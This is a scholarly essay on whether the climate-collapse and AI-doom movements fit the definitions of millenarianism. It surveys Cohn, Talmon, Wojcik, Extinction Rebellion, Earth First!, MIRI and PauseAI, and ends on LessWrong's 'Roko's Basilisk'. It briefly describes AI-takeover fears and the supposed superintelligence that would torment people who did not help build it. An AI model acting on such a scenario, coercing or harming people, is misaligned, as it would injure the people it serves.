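# The charge that climate collapse and AI doom movements are millenarian

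## What millenarianism is, and which movements are accused of it

Millenarianism is the expectation of an imminent, total and collective transformation of life on earth that brings salvation to a faithful group. The word comes from Christian theology, but from about the 1950s historians, anthropologists and sociologists used it for movements in many religions and for some secular ones. Critics now apply it to two movements that warn of catastrophe in secular terms. One is the climate collapse movement, the activists and writers who expect climate change to bring down societies soon. The other is the AI doom movement, the people and groups who campaign on the view that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task, is likely to kill or permanently disempower humanity. Either movement could resemble a millenarian one and still be right about the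 danger.

### From Revelation 20 to a general term

The source of millenarianism is a brief passage in the twentieth chapter of Revelation, the last book of the New Testament. Satan lies bound while beheaded martyrs come back to life and reign with Christ for a thousand years. Satan then gets loose for a short while, and after his final defeat come the general resurrection and the last judgment. The words "millennialism" and "millenarianism" come from the Latin for a thousand, and "chiliasm", which some historians of Christianity still use, comes from the Greek.

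Christians soon disagreed about how literally to take the passage. In the second century, Irenaeus and Justin Martyr expected Jesus to return in the flesh and rule on earth, according to CDAMM, the online *Critical Dictionary of Apocalyptic and Millenarian Movements*. Origen and Augustine interpreted the reign spiritually, and Augustine's *City of God* spread that interpretation through much of medieval theology. Joachim of Fiore, a twelfth-century abbot in southern Italy, revived the literal hope. Later Christians also disagreed about the order of events. Premillennialists expect Jesus to return before the thousand years and end the present world. Postmillennialists expect him to return afterwards, and believe Christians must build the kingdom themselves.

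Scholars then applied the word beyond Christianity, to Muslims awaiting the Mahdi, a rightly guided deliverer, and to Buddhists awaiting Maitreya, the next Buddha. They also applied it to the "cargo cults" of the South Pacific and to the Ghost Dance of the late nineteenth century, in which Native Americans awaited the return of the buffalo and the destruction of the white settlers. In *Millenarism* (1968), an encyclopedia article that later reference works still cite, the sociologist Yonina Talmon reported that scholars now used the term for a type of movement, wherever it occurred, and no longer for a doctrine about one chapter of the Bible.

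Scholars extended the term to secular politics in a similar way. Jones (2022), in *Secular Apocalyptic Thought*, begins with Eric Voegelin, who argued in 1938 that communism and fascism had inherited the medieval vision of a perfect empire. Norman Cohn (1957) ended *The Pursuit of the Millennium*, a history of medieval sects, by arguing that modern revolutionaries held the same hopes without the religious language. By then a movement could be called millenarian without believing in a God, a Bible or a thousand-year reign, so scholars had to set new criteria for the term.

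### Four scholars' definitions

Cohn's answer is the one that most later writers borrow or amend. The salvation that millenarians expect has, on his account, five features.

- It is collective: the faithful enjoy it as a group. In 1420 preachers among the Taborites, the radical wing of the Hussite movement in Bohemia, told believers to take refuge in five towns that would escape the coming destruction.
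- It is terrestrial, which means that it happens on this earth and not in a heaven elsewhere. The poor who marched on the First Crusade looked for it in the actual city of Jerusalem. In the legends about them that Cohn retells, their beggar-king, Tafur, pledges to stay and defend the place when the barons go home to their wives and estates.
- It is imminent, coming both soon and suddenly. Konrad Schmid, who led a sect of flagellants in Thuringia in the 1360s, gave 1369 as the year of the Last Judgment.
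- It is total. Life on earth becomes perfect, where a reformer would settle for better. Joachim of Fiore foresaw an Age of the Spirit in which humanity would live in contemplation, as if in one vast monastery.
- It is miraculous: supernatural agencies bring it about or help to. Thomas Müntzer, a preacher of the Reformation whom Cohn treats as heir to the medieval sects, led a peasant army against the princes' artillery at Frankenhausen in 1525, sure that God would fight on its side. A hostile account has him promising to catch the cannonballs in his sleeves. The princes' troops killed thousands.

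Cohn's list is easy to apply to different movements, since only the fifth item requires anything supernatural. *Activism for End Times* (Skrimshire, 2019), a study of climate protest by a scholar of political theology, attributes the list's lasting appeal to the fact that it isn't tied to a particular time or place. Those who apply it to secular groups tend to drop the fifth item and keep the other four, as the political scientist Martha Lee did when she found the American environmental group Earth First! an almost perfect fit. Cohn's list doesn't specify how far a movement can depart from its criteria and still count as millenarian.

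Talmon's definition is close to Cohn's. She describes millenarian movements as expecting "imminent, total, ultimate, this-worldly, collective salvation". She adds "ultimate", meaning that history ends in a final, irrevocable state. Her definition leaves out the miracle, but she says believers are always vague about how the new order will arrive and trust divine intervention to bring it about. She also spells out traits that Cohn's five features leave implicit. History follows a predetermined plan, and a basic division separates followers from everyone else. The followers are the elect, who know the end is coming and survive it. Most movements have a messiah and a charismatic leader, but some have neither.

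Talmon observes that the millenarian process normally has two phases, catastrophe and then redemption, and that movements differ in which they emphasize. Most combine the two, she writes, but "in a number of cases one appears without the other". This is in tension with a definition based on salvation, and it matters a good deal for secular cases. If catastrophe alone can qualify, the category can include people who foresee only ruin.

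Catherine Wessinger, a historian of religions, came to millennialism through a figure outside Christianity, Annie Besant (1847–1933). Besant was a British atheist and socialist who became a Theosophist in 1889, moved to India and announced the coming of a World Teacher. She believed in both steady human progress and a messiah, a combination that scholars of the time had ruled out. Wessinger (2024) explains in *Why Study Millennialism Today?* that this case led her to replace the Christian terms with two of her own. Catastrophic millennialism is the belief that humanity is in constant decline and that a superhuman agent must destroy the present world before the elect can have their kingdom. Progressive millennialism is the belief that humanity is improving and that people following a divine or superhuman plan can bring about collective salvation. "Progressive" here describes a view of history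 and does not mean left-wing, gradual or gentle; Wessinger accepts Mao's Great Leap Forward as an example.

Her general definition is looser than Cohn's in three ways. Salvation may be heavenly as well as earthly. It need not be total, but the faithful will enjoy well-being and escape the unpleasant limits of the human condition. The agent may be "superhuman" where Cohn had "supernatural", so the definition includes groups that wait for extraterrestrials. She keeps the requirements of salvation and some power or plan above ordinary human effort.

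Wessinger uses "millennialism" for the whole field, and many scholars treat it as a synonym of "millenarianism". Skrimshire prefers to distinguish them, using "millennialism" for belief in a coming time of peace and "millenarianism" for the political struggle to establish it. He concedes that not everyone accepts the distinction.

All three scholars describe people who think the great change is certain, whereas members of the accused movements mostly say that disaster will come unless people act. The folklorist Daniel Wojcik supplied a category for such conditional beliefs in *Avertive Apocalypticism* (2011). Apocalypticism, from the Greek for "unveiling", is the belief that the present world will soon end in catastrophe and that this end reveals a hidden meaning in history. It is usually fatalistic. Wojcik notes that American evangelicals who follow premillennial Dispensationalism regard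 attempts to prevent the destruction as hopeless and often as heresy. In avertive apocalypticism, destruction is still imminent, but believers can prevent or postpone it by taking specific spiritual or ritual actions. Where they also expect those actions to bring in a perfect age, Wojcik calls the belief avertive millennialism.

Wojcik's main cases are religious. Veronica Lueken of Queens, New York, said the Virgin Mary had warned her of a comet and a world war that would together kill three-quarters of mankind unless people prayed the rosary and returned to traditional Catholic faith. The Church Universal and Triumphant built fallout shelters in Montana and chanted to ward off a nuclear attack that its leader thought might come on 15 March 1990. When no attack came, she credited the members' prayers. In these examples, human effort works only because it obeys a higher authority. Wojcik calls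 this subordination the deterministic streak in avertive belief.

But he extends the idea to people who appeal to no higher authority. His chapter groups Jonathan Schell's *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), on nuclear war, with Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* and Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth*, as warnings of disasters that their makers thought preventable. Without the ritual, the prophet and the cosmic plan, the category covers anyone who thinks something terrible is likely and wants others to help stop it, including an epidemiologist warning of an epidemic. Wojcik calls the term recent and exploratory, and says that such secular beliefs are not overtly fatalistic when they involve no cosmic plan and treat the future as open. Avertive apocalypticism describes the form of the accused movements' message better than any other term in the literature, but it is so broad that finding that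 a movement fits it proves rather little.

### The strict sense and the loose sense

Reference works on secular movements often define millenarianism more broadly. CDAMM's *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Millenarianism* uses the word in a "looser sense" that includes any event people predict will suddenly either perfect humanity or bring an apocalypse. The entry can therefore cover both the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects humans and computers to merge, possibly by 2045, and those who fear that the same machines will wipe humanity out.

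The dictionary's general entry on millenarianism says the transformation will come "at some point", so it need not be imminent, but a long period of harmony must follow, either immediately or after a time of discord. The AI entry requires the transformation to be sudden but doesn't require harmony. A forecast that machines will exterminate everyone in 2040 and leave nothing behind is therefore millenarian under the AI entry but, on its face, not under the general one.

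A third entry, *Environmental Millenarianism* (Crockford, 2021), includes climate forecasts in the charge. Crockford writes that "scientific prediction is a form of prophecy" when it concerns the near and distant future, and treats mathematical models as a modern way of calculating the day and hour of the end. On that reading, climate scientists' temperature projections are the same kind of thing as activists' expectations. This is hard to accept as it stands, because Schmid's date was not derived the way a climate projection is. A climate model gives a range of temperatures for each level of emissions, and new measurements can shift that range.

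The loose sense drops at least three things from Cohn's list. It doesn't require salvation, since destruction alone is enough, or an elect, because an extinction leaves no survivors to vindicate. It also doesn't require a supernatural or superhuman agent, or the plan of history that such an agent carries out. It replaces imminence with suddenness, and a sudden change can still be a century away. The remaining meaning is close to the popular sense of "apocalypticism", which CenSAMM's *Apocalypticism* (2021), another entry in the same dictionary, defines as belief in a likely or impending destruction of the world.

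There is a reasonable case for the broad usage, since it brings together material that a narrow definition would separate, and a sociologist studying how people organise around an expected end has no particular reason to care whether that end is supernatural. The objections to it predate both of the accused movements. In 1965 the political theorist Judith Shklar objected that political movements such as communism never promised eternal salvation, and that historians of ideas learn more by drawing distinctions than by looking for continuities. A year later the philosopher Hans Blumenberg added that talk of secularised religion is often used to discredit modern ideas by making them look like illegitimate copies of old ones. Jones thinks later research has largely ignored both of them.

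Jones gives the example of George W. Bush, who said when announcing air strikes on Afghanistan in 2001 that the terrorists might "burrow deeper into caves". Two scholars heard in this a coded reference to Revelation 6, where the mighty hide in caves from the wrath of God. Jones thinks the simpler explanation is that Bush meant actual caves. He argues that the scholars' inference is a fallacy, because catastrophic imagery can come from a knowledge of war as well as from religious influence, just as a driveway can be wet from a sprinkler rather than rain. He would speak of secular apocalyptic thought only where the thinker explicitly mentions religious apocalyptic texts, figures or concepts. Without such a mention, he says, nobody can know whether religion influenced the thinker.

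Jones's test can show whether a secular idea came from a religious one, but it doesn't assess resemblance, since two movements can be similar without sharing an origin. The strict sense of millenarianism is better for judging resemblance because it has several parts, each of which a movement may turn out to lack. Under the loose sense, anyone who predicts human extinction is automatically a millenarian, so the label adds no information beyond the prediction.

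### The movements accused

The best-known climate movement accused of millenarianism is Extinction Rebellion, a protest movement that began in Britain in 2018 and calls for sustained mass civil disobedience. It demands that governments "tell the truth" about the climate, and its members believe it may already be too late to avert some disasters. Skrimshire records that critics have called it a "new millenarian cult".

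Deep Adaptation, which is gloomier, grew out of a 2018 paper by Jem Bendell, then a professor at the University of Cumbria. He judged social collapse inevitable, catastrophe probable and human extinction possible, and asked how people should live with that. French collapsology dates from a 2015 book by Pablo Servigne and Raphaël Stevens, *Comment tout peut s'effondrer* ("How everything can collapse"). They proposed the word, half in jest, for the study of how industrial civilisation might break down and what could follow, and they looked at energy, finance and the loss of species as well as climate. The three movements differ on whether people can avert catastrophe, the belief that defines Wojcik's category. Extinction Rebellion is broadly avertive, while Bendell's paper holds that people can't prevent collapse but can still reduce the harm.

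Climate science is distinct from these movements, though the two overlap because activists draw on scientific reports and some scientists share their alarm. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which the United Nations created in 1988, reviews published research and sets out what different amounts of warming would probably do. Its 2018 report on warming of 1.5 °C describes more storms, fires, droughts and floods, but does not forecast that civilisation will fall by a set date. Crockford reports that when the journalist David Wallace-Wells published "The Uninhabitable Earth", a 2017 article about the worst outcomes of warming, some climate scientists were among those who criticised it. She also associates millennial belief more strongly with radical environmentalists than with mainstream ones, who expect technology, regulation and changed consumption to keep the damage small.

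The central organisation on the AI side is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute to build superintelligence, but later came to believe that doing so without further knowledge would be fatal. For most of its existence MIRI worked on the mathematics of alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or humanity intend. In 2024 it shifted its priority to public persuasion and policy. Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that superintelligence would kill everyone, whoever built it.

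Besides MIRI, the AI doom movement includes campaign groups. PauseAI, which Joep Meindertsma started in the Netherlands in 2023, wants an international treaty to halt the training of the most powerful systems until someone can show how to make them safe. Stop AI, a smaller group in the San Francisco Bay Area, wants a permanent ban and has blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices. Both groups are avertive almost by definition, since people who thought the end inevitable would have little reason to campaign for a treaty or a ban.

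AI safety research is different from the AI doom movement and much larger. Researchers test models for dangerous abilities, study their inner workings and look for training methods that make them behave as intended. Many work at the companies that the campaigners want to stop, and a researcher can spend a career in the field while thinking human extinction very improbable. Here too the groups overlap. MIRI was a research group for two decades, and some safety researchers privately put the danger about as high as the campaigners do. The AI doom movement is distinguished by combining a confident expectation of disaster with a public campaign built on it.

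### Three versions of the charge

People who call these movements millenarian may mean any of three things, and often slide from one to another within a paragraph.

The mildest version of the charge is that the movement resembles an end-time religion. Crockford's entry is mostly of this kind, as is the work of scholars who mean no insult by the comparison. Evidence about what members believe and how they organise can settle whether the resemblance holds, if the critic has said which definition of millenarianism they are using.

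Critics who make a claim of unreliability go further and treat the resemblance as a reason to disbelieve the warning. Breakthrough Journal's *After Revelatory Environmentalism*, a critical essay on environmental thought, points to the "sheer weight of falsified predictions" and to how well environmental apocalypticism survives them. Resemblance alone doesn't justify this conclusion, so the critic needs a further argument, and two are common. One is a debunking argument, which holds that the belief is unjustified because its causes, such as a psychological need for meaning, have nothing to do with its truth. The other compares the warning with a reference class of similar past cases and concludes that, because every earlier prediction of the end has failed, this one probably will too.

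The remaining claim is that such movements are dangerous. Skrimshire quotes a climate campaigner who, writing about Extinction Rebellion in 2018, worried that most of them, from the Anabaptists who seized Münster in the sixteenth century to Islamic State, "do not end well", because they unleash strong emotions and tend towards extreme acts and messianic leaders. This claim does not depend on the warning being false, since people can do terrible things to prevent a real catastrophe. A false warning also does not necessarily make a movement harmful.

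Both of the stronger claims rely on historical evidence, so the choice of definition matters. The failed date predictions and the massacres come mainly from movements that were millenarian in the strict sense, meaning that they expected a redeemer to come and a faithful remnant to be saved. A critic who calls Extinction Rebellion or PauseAI millenarian in the loose sense, and then cites Müntzer's record against them, has changed definitions partway through the argument. The inference might still hold if the new movements share the features that made the older ones fail or kill, but the critic would have to show this for each feature.

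## Climate activism read as millenarian religion

Earth First! fits the term "millenarian" better than any other environmental group scholars have applied it to. Five disaffected conservationists founded it in the United States in April 1980. Its members believed that every species has an equal right to live, that industrial society would inevitably fall, and that they had a duty to help it fall. They practised "monkeywrenching", the sabotage of equipment that threatened wild land. At their first protest, in 1981, they draped the Glen Canyon Dam in Arizona with a banner showing a black crack.

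Martha Lee, who judged the group an almost perfect fit for Cohn's criteria, set out her case in *Environmental Apocalypse* (1997). In Crockford's summary, Lee found five millennial traits in what members believed during the 1980s:

- They awaited an imminent apocalypse.
- The apocalypse would end the existing social order, industrial capitalism.
- They were an elect, because they understood how much wilderness mattered and could prepare the Earth by saving what little remained.
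- The fall of industrial capitalism would open the final stage of human history.
- That stage would be a golden age, in which wilderness returned and people lived in harmony with other species.

These are beliefs about the future, and they fit together. Saving one patch of forest made sense even if loggers cut down the rest, because the patch would last into the age to come. The beliefs lack only the miracle in Cohn's definition of millenarianism. Dave Foreman, one of the founders, also called monkeywrenching a "sacrament", but Lee's case doesn't depend on remarks like that.

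Members' beliefs soon diverged. Some of the first generation came to think that no humans would survive the transformation, a change Lee describes as millennialism turning apocalyptic. Meanwhile the movement grew from a few hundred people to thousands. Many newcomers were social justice activists who thought that humans could learn to live within nature and that everyone would have an equal place in the new order. The two sides fell out in 1987, when an article in the movement's journal suggested that AIDS might benefit the environment by culling the human population. Newer members found this fascist and cruel. Much of the first generation left, and in 1990 the remaining activists renounced tree spiking, which meant hammering nails into trunks to wreck saws. Members still foresee an ecological crisis and hope that small, ecologically conscious communities will survive it.

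So Earth First!, the best example in the literature, covers only a few hundred people for part of one decade. After the split, neither side had all five traits. Those who expected human extinction no longer believed in a golden age in which people would live in harmony with nature, and the newcomers no longer believed in an elect. Whether Earth First! is evidence that radical environmentalism is millenarian therefore depends on which period or faction is meant.

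### Forecasts and prophecies

Crockford's category, environmental millenarianism, is much wider than Lee's. It includes MOVE, a commune of black radical environmentalists in Philadelphia who regarded humans and animals as moral equals and believed that industry was poisoning the world. In 1985 police dropped a bomb on MOVE's house, killing six adults and five children. The category also includes Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who killed three people with parcel bombs between 1978 and 1995. Crockford calls him a "forcer of the end", meaning someone who uses violence to bring on the collapse and the golden age beyond it. By her account, MOVE's members were trying to avert an environmental apocalypse, which puts them closer to Wojcik's avertive category than to Cohn's. Kaczynski wanted the collapse, but he acted alone, and millenarian salvation is collective.

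Crockford uses the category most broadly when she counts scientific prediction as "a form of prophecy". She supports this with the term "scientific millenarianism", from a 1999 essay by Alvin Weinberg, which she applies to predictions about events hundreds or thousands of years away. Such predictions are an odd basis for a charge of millenarianism, because millenarians expect the transformation to come soon.

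Her history of climate science also weighs against the comparison with millenarian religion. In 1896 the Swedish scientist Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by as much as 5 °C. He was describing the effect of a given cause, and for decades hardly anyone took notice. Scientists who considered it thought the oceans would absorb the excess gas, until Roger Revelle and Hans Suess contradicted them in 1957. Their correction differed from the revisions a prophet's followers may make to a prediction, because it concerned a physical assumption that anyone with the right measurements could check.

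Crockford reports the modern forecast in two ways. In one passage, she writes that models project 3.7–4.8 °C of warming by the end of the century if nobody takes significant action. In another, she writes that temperatures are forecast to rise by 4–6 °C by 2100. The second version sounds like prophecy, mainly because it omits the condition that nobody acts.

She gives a better account elsewhere in the entry, where she writes that environmental millenarian beliefs fill the "area of doubt between the prediction and the future". On this view, the millenarian part is whatever people add to the forecast. She gives the example of the English writer Paul Kingsnorth, who belongs to the Dark Mountain Project, a network of writers and artists. He thinks that industrial society will certainly crash and that people may be better off not saving it, because a society more in harmony with nature could follow.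 Climate models can predict the temperatures in that story, but the better society is Kingsnorth's addition. His hope for it is milder than the one Lee found in Earth First!, and it is fair to call it millennial, though that is not a criticism of the models.

### The press and Extinction Rebellion

Newspaper and magazine columnists were less careful about what they were comparing. In April 2019, the online magazine Spiked ran an article by Austin Williams headlined "Extinction Rebellion: The New Millenarian Cult". Seagrave (2023), in *Protest in the Face of Catastrophe*, an anthropologist's study of the movement, quotes it with five more from the British right-wing press, all published between 7 and 12 October 2019, during the first week of a two-week protest in London. The columnists called the protesters an "upper-middle class death cult", a "hysterical doomsday cult" and a "primeval, anti-capitalist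 cult". Toby Young, in The Spectator, compared them to evangelicals possessed by the Holy Spirit.

Most of these phrases describe how the protesters looked and sounded. The closest to a claim about doctrine is the headline in which The Sun accused them of treating suffering as the only route to salvation. Seagrave thinks the comparison serves to place the movement outside reasonable politics by making it look fanatical and out of date. Seagrave seems right about the effect, but a comparison made with a hostile motive can still be accurate. Policy Exchange, an influential think tank, made a different accusation, calling the movement extremist in a 72-page report. An official counter-terrorism guide also briefly listed Extinction Rebellion alongside neo-Nazi and jihadist groups.

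The movement did invite some of this. Overland's *The eschatology of climate change* quotes one of its founders, Gail Bradbrook, as saying that "you have to use biblical language" to talk about a mass extinction. Her remark would pass Jones's test for religious influence, since she mentions the source herself. But she was explaining her choice of words, and people can borrow the Bible's language for disaster without expecting the ending the Bible foretells. Greenpeace also used biblical imagery in 2009, when it sent four horsemen through Copenhagen during a climate summit to represent famine, pestilence, war and death.

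Extinction Rebellion's British branch also published *Christianity and Protest* (2019), which presents the views of Cullan Joyce, a lecturer at the Catholic Theological College in Melbourne who rejects the idea that climate change is God's will or a sign of the End Times. If these were the last days and humans were causing them, he argues, humans would be acting against God by destroying the world "before its time". A page about one sympathetic theologian doesn't establish what the members believe, but it is hard to reconcile with the picture of a cult that welcomes the end.

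### Grief and funerals

Seagrave did his fieldwork from late August to mid-October 2019, mostly in York. He went to weekly meetings, interviewed activists and joined two large protests, in Manchester and London. He also took part in a five-hour grief workshop with 15 participants. The workshop followed a method devised by the American writer Joanna Macy, who combines Buddhism, ecology and systems theory. An outside network ran it, but activists often attended such events.

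Participants began by naming what they were grateful for. They then walked around the room, stopped in pairs and held each other's gaze while the leaders read out losses: the Amazon rainforest, extinct species, murdered environmental activists and a safe future. Some people cried. In a later exercise, one partner spoke for the present and the other for people seven generations ahead. Seagrave's partner apologised for leaving him to survive in a wasteland. The session finished with to-do lists, and afterwards the mood was more relieved than determined.

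An outsider might understandably find this religious, since it has confession, shared emotion, a teacher whose books the participants read aloud, and a fixed order of stages. But it lacks a promise of salvation. Seagrave's partner imagined a future in which people had neither died out nor been saved, and were living with the damage.

Seagrave concludes that the activists "are not millenarians", whom he defines as people who see in disaster a promise of revelation and salvation. He borrows an idea from the French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy and calls the activists doomsayers, who announce a catastrophe so that others will prevent it. Dupuy's doomsayer must treat the disaster as fated, or nobody will believe in it, and also as something that might not happen, or nobody will act. Seagrave's evidence includes a movement pamphlet that calls the coming breakdown an "unhallowed horror", a phrase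 that rules out a redeeming purpose. The activists he met also agreed that their job was to raise the alarm, not to offer a vision of the future.

The distinction is useful, but some of his own material doesn't fit it. At a rally in London's Russell Square, a speaker told the crowd that they held "the sacred seeds for a world transformation" and that their grief was consciousness evolving. An activist he calls Ed, sitting in a blocked street in Manchester, felt he had glimpsed "the tantalising prospect of a better world". Both examples come close to what Wojcik calls avertive millennialism, in which the effort to prevent disaster also brings in a new age. Still, one speech and one activist's feelings are weak evidence of a shared doctrine.

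The activists also disagreed about what was coming. Luke, a veteran campaigner influenced by Deep Adaptation, had no hope for the human race and said success would mean leaving a habitable planet for whatever organisms came next. The Earth First! members who expected no humans to survive had a similar outlook, but Luke took no comfort in it. Emily, a student, thought people like him sensationalised the science and were in effect giving up, which did nothing for people already suffering in poorer countries. Seagrave found that the movement had no formal way to settle such differences, so it is risky to attribute any single belief about the end to all its members.

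In a longer study, *Sacred Waters, Sacred Earth*, Maria Nita, a scholar of religion at the Open University, examines what she calls protest death rituals. She drew on fieldwork between 2019 and 2022 that covered more than fifty protest actions, ten extended interviews and weekly meetings in Bath. In a "die-in", protesters fall to the ground and lie in silence. In February 2020, Christian activists carried four small coffins to a meeting of the Church of England's General Synod to represent children whom climate change had killed or would kill. In Bath, activists floated like corpses in the Roman Baths.

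Nita compares these actions with real funerals. A funeral separates the dead from the living and then gives the dead a place in the community's memory. Extinction leaves nobody to remember the dead, and a die-in has bystanders but no mourners. She concludes that the rituals let people contemplate extinction "without the possibility of salvation and memorialization". The people lying on the pavement act out a death that nobody survives, which is close to the opposite of a millenarian rite. The Taborites who took refuge in their five towns were acting out their own rescue.

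Nita does find a strong religious inheritance in Extinction Rebellion, which took much from the modern Pagans who joined Britain's road protests in the 1990s and from Christian ideas of sacrifice and vulnerability. Its members don't have to share either faith. The woman who organised the action at the Roman Baths was neither Pagan nor religious, but she had a degree in religious studies and told Nita that she "loved ritual". Nita also noticed that activists seldom spoke of the Earth as sacred at public events.

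Nita does call the road protests "millenarian", but her evidence here is weaker. She relies on the ethnographer Andy Letcher, who described tree-dwellers with painted faces confronting security guards under arc lights, as if in "the last pitched battle of some ancient tribe". Letcher was recording how the scene felt to him at the time. Showing that the protesters were millenarian would require evidence that they themselves expected a final battle and something to follow it.

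### Early Christians and Dutch tweets

Two other studies looked for resemblances to religion in general and found them. In *Responses to Apocalypse*, Joyce (2020), the theologian whose views appear on the website of Extinction Rebellion's British branch, compares the movement with Christianity before about the year 150. He finds that both groups describe events in the world as apocalyptic, feel vulnerable to what is coming, and face it as a community with strategies for coping. The main difference, he argues, is that the activists choose to be vulnerable, for instance by inviting arrest, whereas the early Christians more often had persecution imposed on them.

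All three parallels concern how people respond to a threat, so they would also fit a town preparing for a siege. The early Christians also expected Christ to return, and that belief made them millenarian, to the extent that they were. Joyce acknowledges that the activists lack the distinctive religiosity of the early Church.

Joyce's evidence about the movement is also limited. The published article's notes cite the movement's web pages and conversations with members. In the reviewers' reports, which the journal has published, one reviewer complained that an early draft contained no real empirical data, and another addressed Joyce as a participant in the events. Joyce revised the article before the journal accepted it. It is best read as a sympathetic theologian's comparison, not as a measure of what activists believe.

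Gürlesin (2024), in *Social Media, Environmental Activism and Implicit Religion*, has far more data. He collected 5,165 Dutch-language posts that Extinction Rebellion Nederland put on X, formerly Twitter, between January 2020 and December 2023. "Implicit religion" is a concept from the British scholar Edward Bailey, who applied it to secular activities that people pursue with a commitment like that of believers. Gürlesin found it in six themes:

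- convictions that members hold in common, such as the urgency of the crisis
- a purpose beyond the practical, such as protecting nature for its own sake
- devotion, which members show by risking arrest
- a sense of belonging among people who call themselves "rebels"
- the feeling that activism gives a life meaning
- hope in the face of an uncertain future

He took these themes from existing theory, then found examples of each in the posts. A search of this kind is very likely to succeed, because a striking trade union or a losing football club also has shared values, devotion, solidarity and hope. The study can show that the movement's public language fits the six themes, but without a comparison group that doesn't fit them, it can't show that the fit means much.

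The vocabulary count has a similar problem. For the wider project, researchers listed explicitly and implicitly religious terms and searched for them in the 2023 posts of 44 Dutch environmental organisations. Among the most prominent were the words for sustainability and biodiversity, and "CO2". An environmental group could hardly avoid using religious vocabulary if terms like "CO2" count as religious.

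None of the six themes is a belief about the end of the world, so the study doesn't support the charge of millenarianism even if one accepts all its findings. The most dramatic post that Gürlesin quotes compares the activists, or perhaps everyone, to the orchestra playing on the Titanic. The account's leading hashtag, which demanded an end to fossil fuel subsidies, is more typical. A government could meet that demand without any change in human nature. The posts also come from one official account and were worded for the public, and individual members may have quite different expectations.

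### Acting without hope

Activists like Luke are harder to explain because they keep protesting against a disaster that they don't expect anyone to prevent. This is puzzling if protest is simply a means to an end. Some scholars of religion have offered a biocultural explanation, which combines evolved psychology with culture. The scholars call the story these activists live by the "Green Apocalypse". In this story, climate change is ending the world, the fossil fuel lobby is to blame, and almost nothing can be done, but people who resist together may still save themselves morally or spiritually.

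The explanation begins with the claim that storytelling evolved as a way to rehearse danger. Nobody can learn from experience how to face the end of the world, so people imagine it, which makes them anxious. Anxious people who cannot control a threat tend to fall back on ritual, meaning fixed actions that they feel they must perform correctly and whose practical purpose is unclear. Protest then restores activists' feeling of agency. The argument resembles Max Weber's account of Calvinists, who believed that God had already decided whom to save and worked hard for reassurance. The argument's examples include Greta Thunberg's 2019 crossing of the Atlantic by sailing boat.

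This reading may be partly right. Seagrave saw people leave the York workshop visibly relieved, although that was a workshop and not a protest. The Thunberg example is weak, because a campaigner who wants others to fly less has an ordinary reason not to fly, and the voyage brought her much publicity. The "Green Apocalypse" is also a composite of websites, declarations, blog posts and other researchers' interviews, and activists usually tell only fragments of it. It does not describe most activists, either. When Jean Léon Boucher and colleagues surveyed self-identified climate activists in several countries in 2021, 27 per cent expected mass extinctions that would include humanity, while 49 per cent thought humanity still had a chance to survive.

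Even for the minority, the theory explains behaviour better than it establishes a millenarian belief, because a moral victory in a dying world differs from the collective, earthly salvation that Cohn had in mind. The theory also does not show whether the activists are right, since people ritualise in response to real dangers too. Its proponents acknowledge this limit and set aside the truth of climate science as they would the truth of a religion they were studying.

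Followers of collapsology can similarly train themselves not to hope. Karl Malmqvist (2025) studied a Swedish online network devoted to collapsology. A former member said that people there called hope "hopium" and discouraged one another from feeling it. Malmqvist thinks the practice helped members detach themselves from mainstream society and its faith in progress. It also separates those who have faced the truth from those who haven't, much as belief in an elect does, but those who have faced it are not promised rescue.

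Rupert Read, a philosopher who spoke for Extinction Rebellion in the media for more than a year, comes closer to the older pattern of catastrophe followed by renewal. In Arc's *Against Climate Grief*, a researcher of religious responses to climate change recalls hearing him discuss what people should carry into the next civilisation, since he considered the end of this one inevitable, and calls this an "end-times prophecy". Read was certain about the ending and expected something to come after it, so he shares more with Earth First! than the people in the die-ins do. But he would have to promise much more than a next civilisation for it to count as a millennium, since it could be poorer or no wiser than this one.

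## AI doom read as millenarian religion

Scholars' reading of AI as apocalyptic religion grew out of research on people who looked forward to an AI apocalypse. In 2008 Robert Geraci, a professor of religious studies, published "Apocalyptic AI", an article about popular science books by Ray Kurzweil and the Carnegie Mellon roboticist Hans Moravec. Both men expected machines to overtake human intelligence within decades and people to keep up by moving their minds into computers. Moravec foresaw a "mind fire" in which computation would spread across the universe, and Kurzweil predicted that the universe would wake up.

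### From Moravec to LessWrong

Geraci argued that these books share four features with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses such as Revelation:

- They divide the world in two. Moravec and Kurzweil oppose mind to body and machine to biology.
- Their authors feel alienated from the world as it is, because brains learn slowly and bodies die.
- They promise a transcendent new world that will end the division.
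- The inhabitants of that world have purified bodies, which in the AI version means that they live on in machines.

CDAMM's summary of Geraci also notes differences from the ancient writers. Evolution takes the role of God, and the old world is seen as ignorant and inadequate rather than wicked. Kurzweil's future still nearly meets Cohn's definition of millenarianism. It is total, collective and, if 2045 counts as soon, imminent, but it involves no miracle.

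The same four features fit AI doom badly. In the future Yudkowsky and Soares describe, the machines kill everyone, so no one is left to enter a better world. Geraci took his definition from hopeful writers, though he also included some gloomier ones. Kevin Warwick, a British engineer, thought robots would come to rule the world, and the AI researcher Hugo de Garis expected a bitter conflict over whether to build godlike machines.

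Later critics thought he had overlooked a medieval source, Joachim of Fiore. They match Joachim's three ages to Kurzweil's six epochs of the universe's history. They place physics and DNA in the Age of the Father, and begin the Age of the Spirit with the merger of humans and machines. Some match was bound to turn up, because six epochs can be divided among three ages in several ways.

The anthropologist Beth Singler brought despair into the comparison in research she presented in 2018, which set two groups side by side. One was a group of transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome suffering, ageing and death, at a two-day conference at a British university. The 50 or 60 attendees were mostly young men. A speaker urged them to redesign human beings to be happier from birth. Singler called this outlook existential hope. When she suggested that the group's search for the ultimate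 ground of ethics sounded like talk about a deity, the members firmly denied it.

Her example of existential despair came from LessWrong, the online forum on rationality that Yudkowsky founded. In 2010 a member called Roko argued that a future superintelligence, built to do the most good, might punish everyone who had known it was possible but had not helped create it. It might even recreate the dead as simulations to torment them. Members called the idea "Roko's Basilisk", after the monster that kills people who see it. Yudkowsky said the post had psychologically harmed some readers, and he banned further discussion. Some members noticed that the idea resembled what they had heard in Sunday school.

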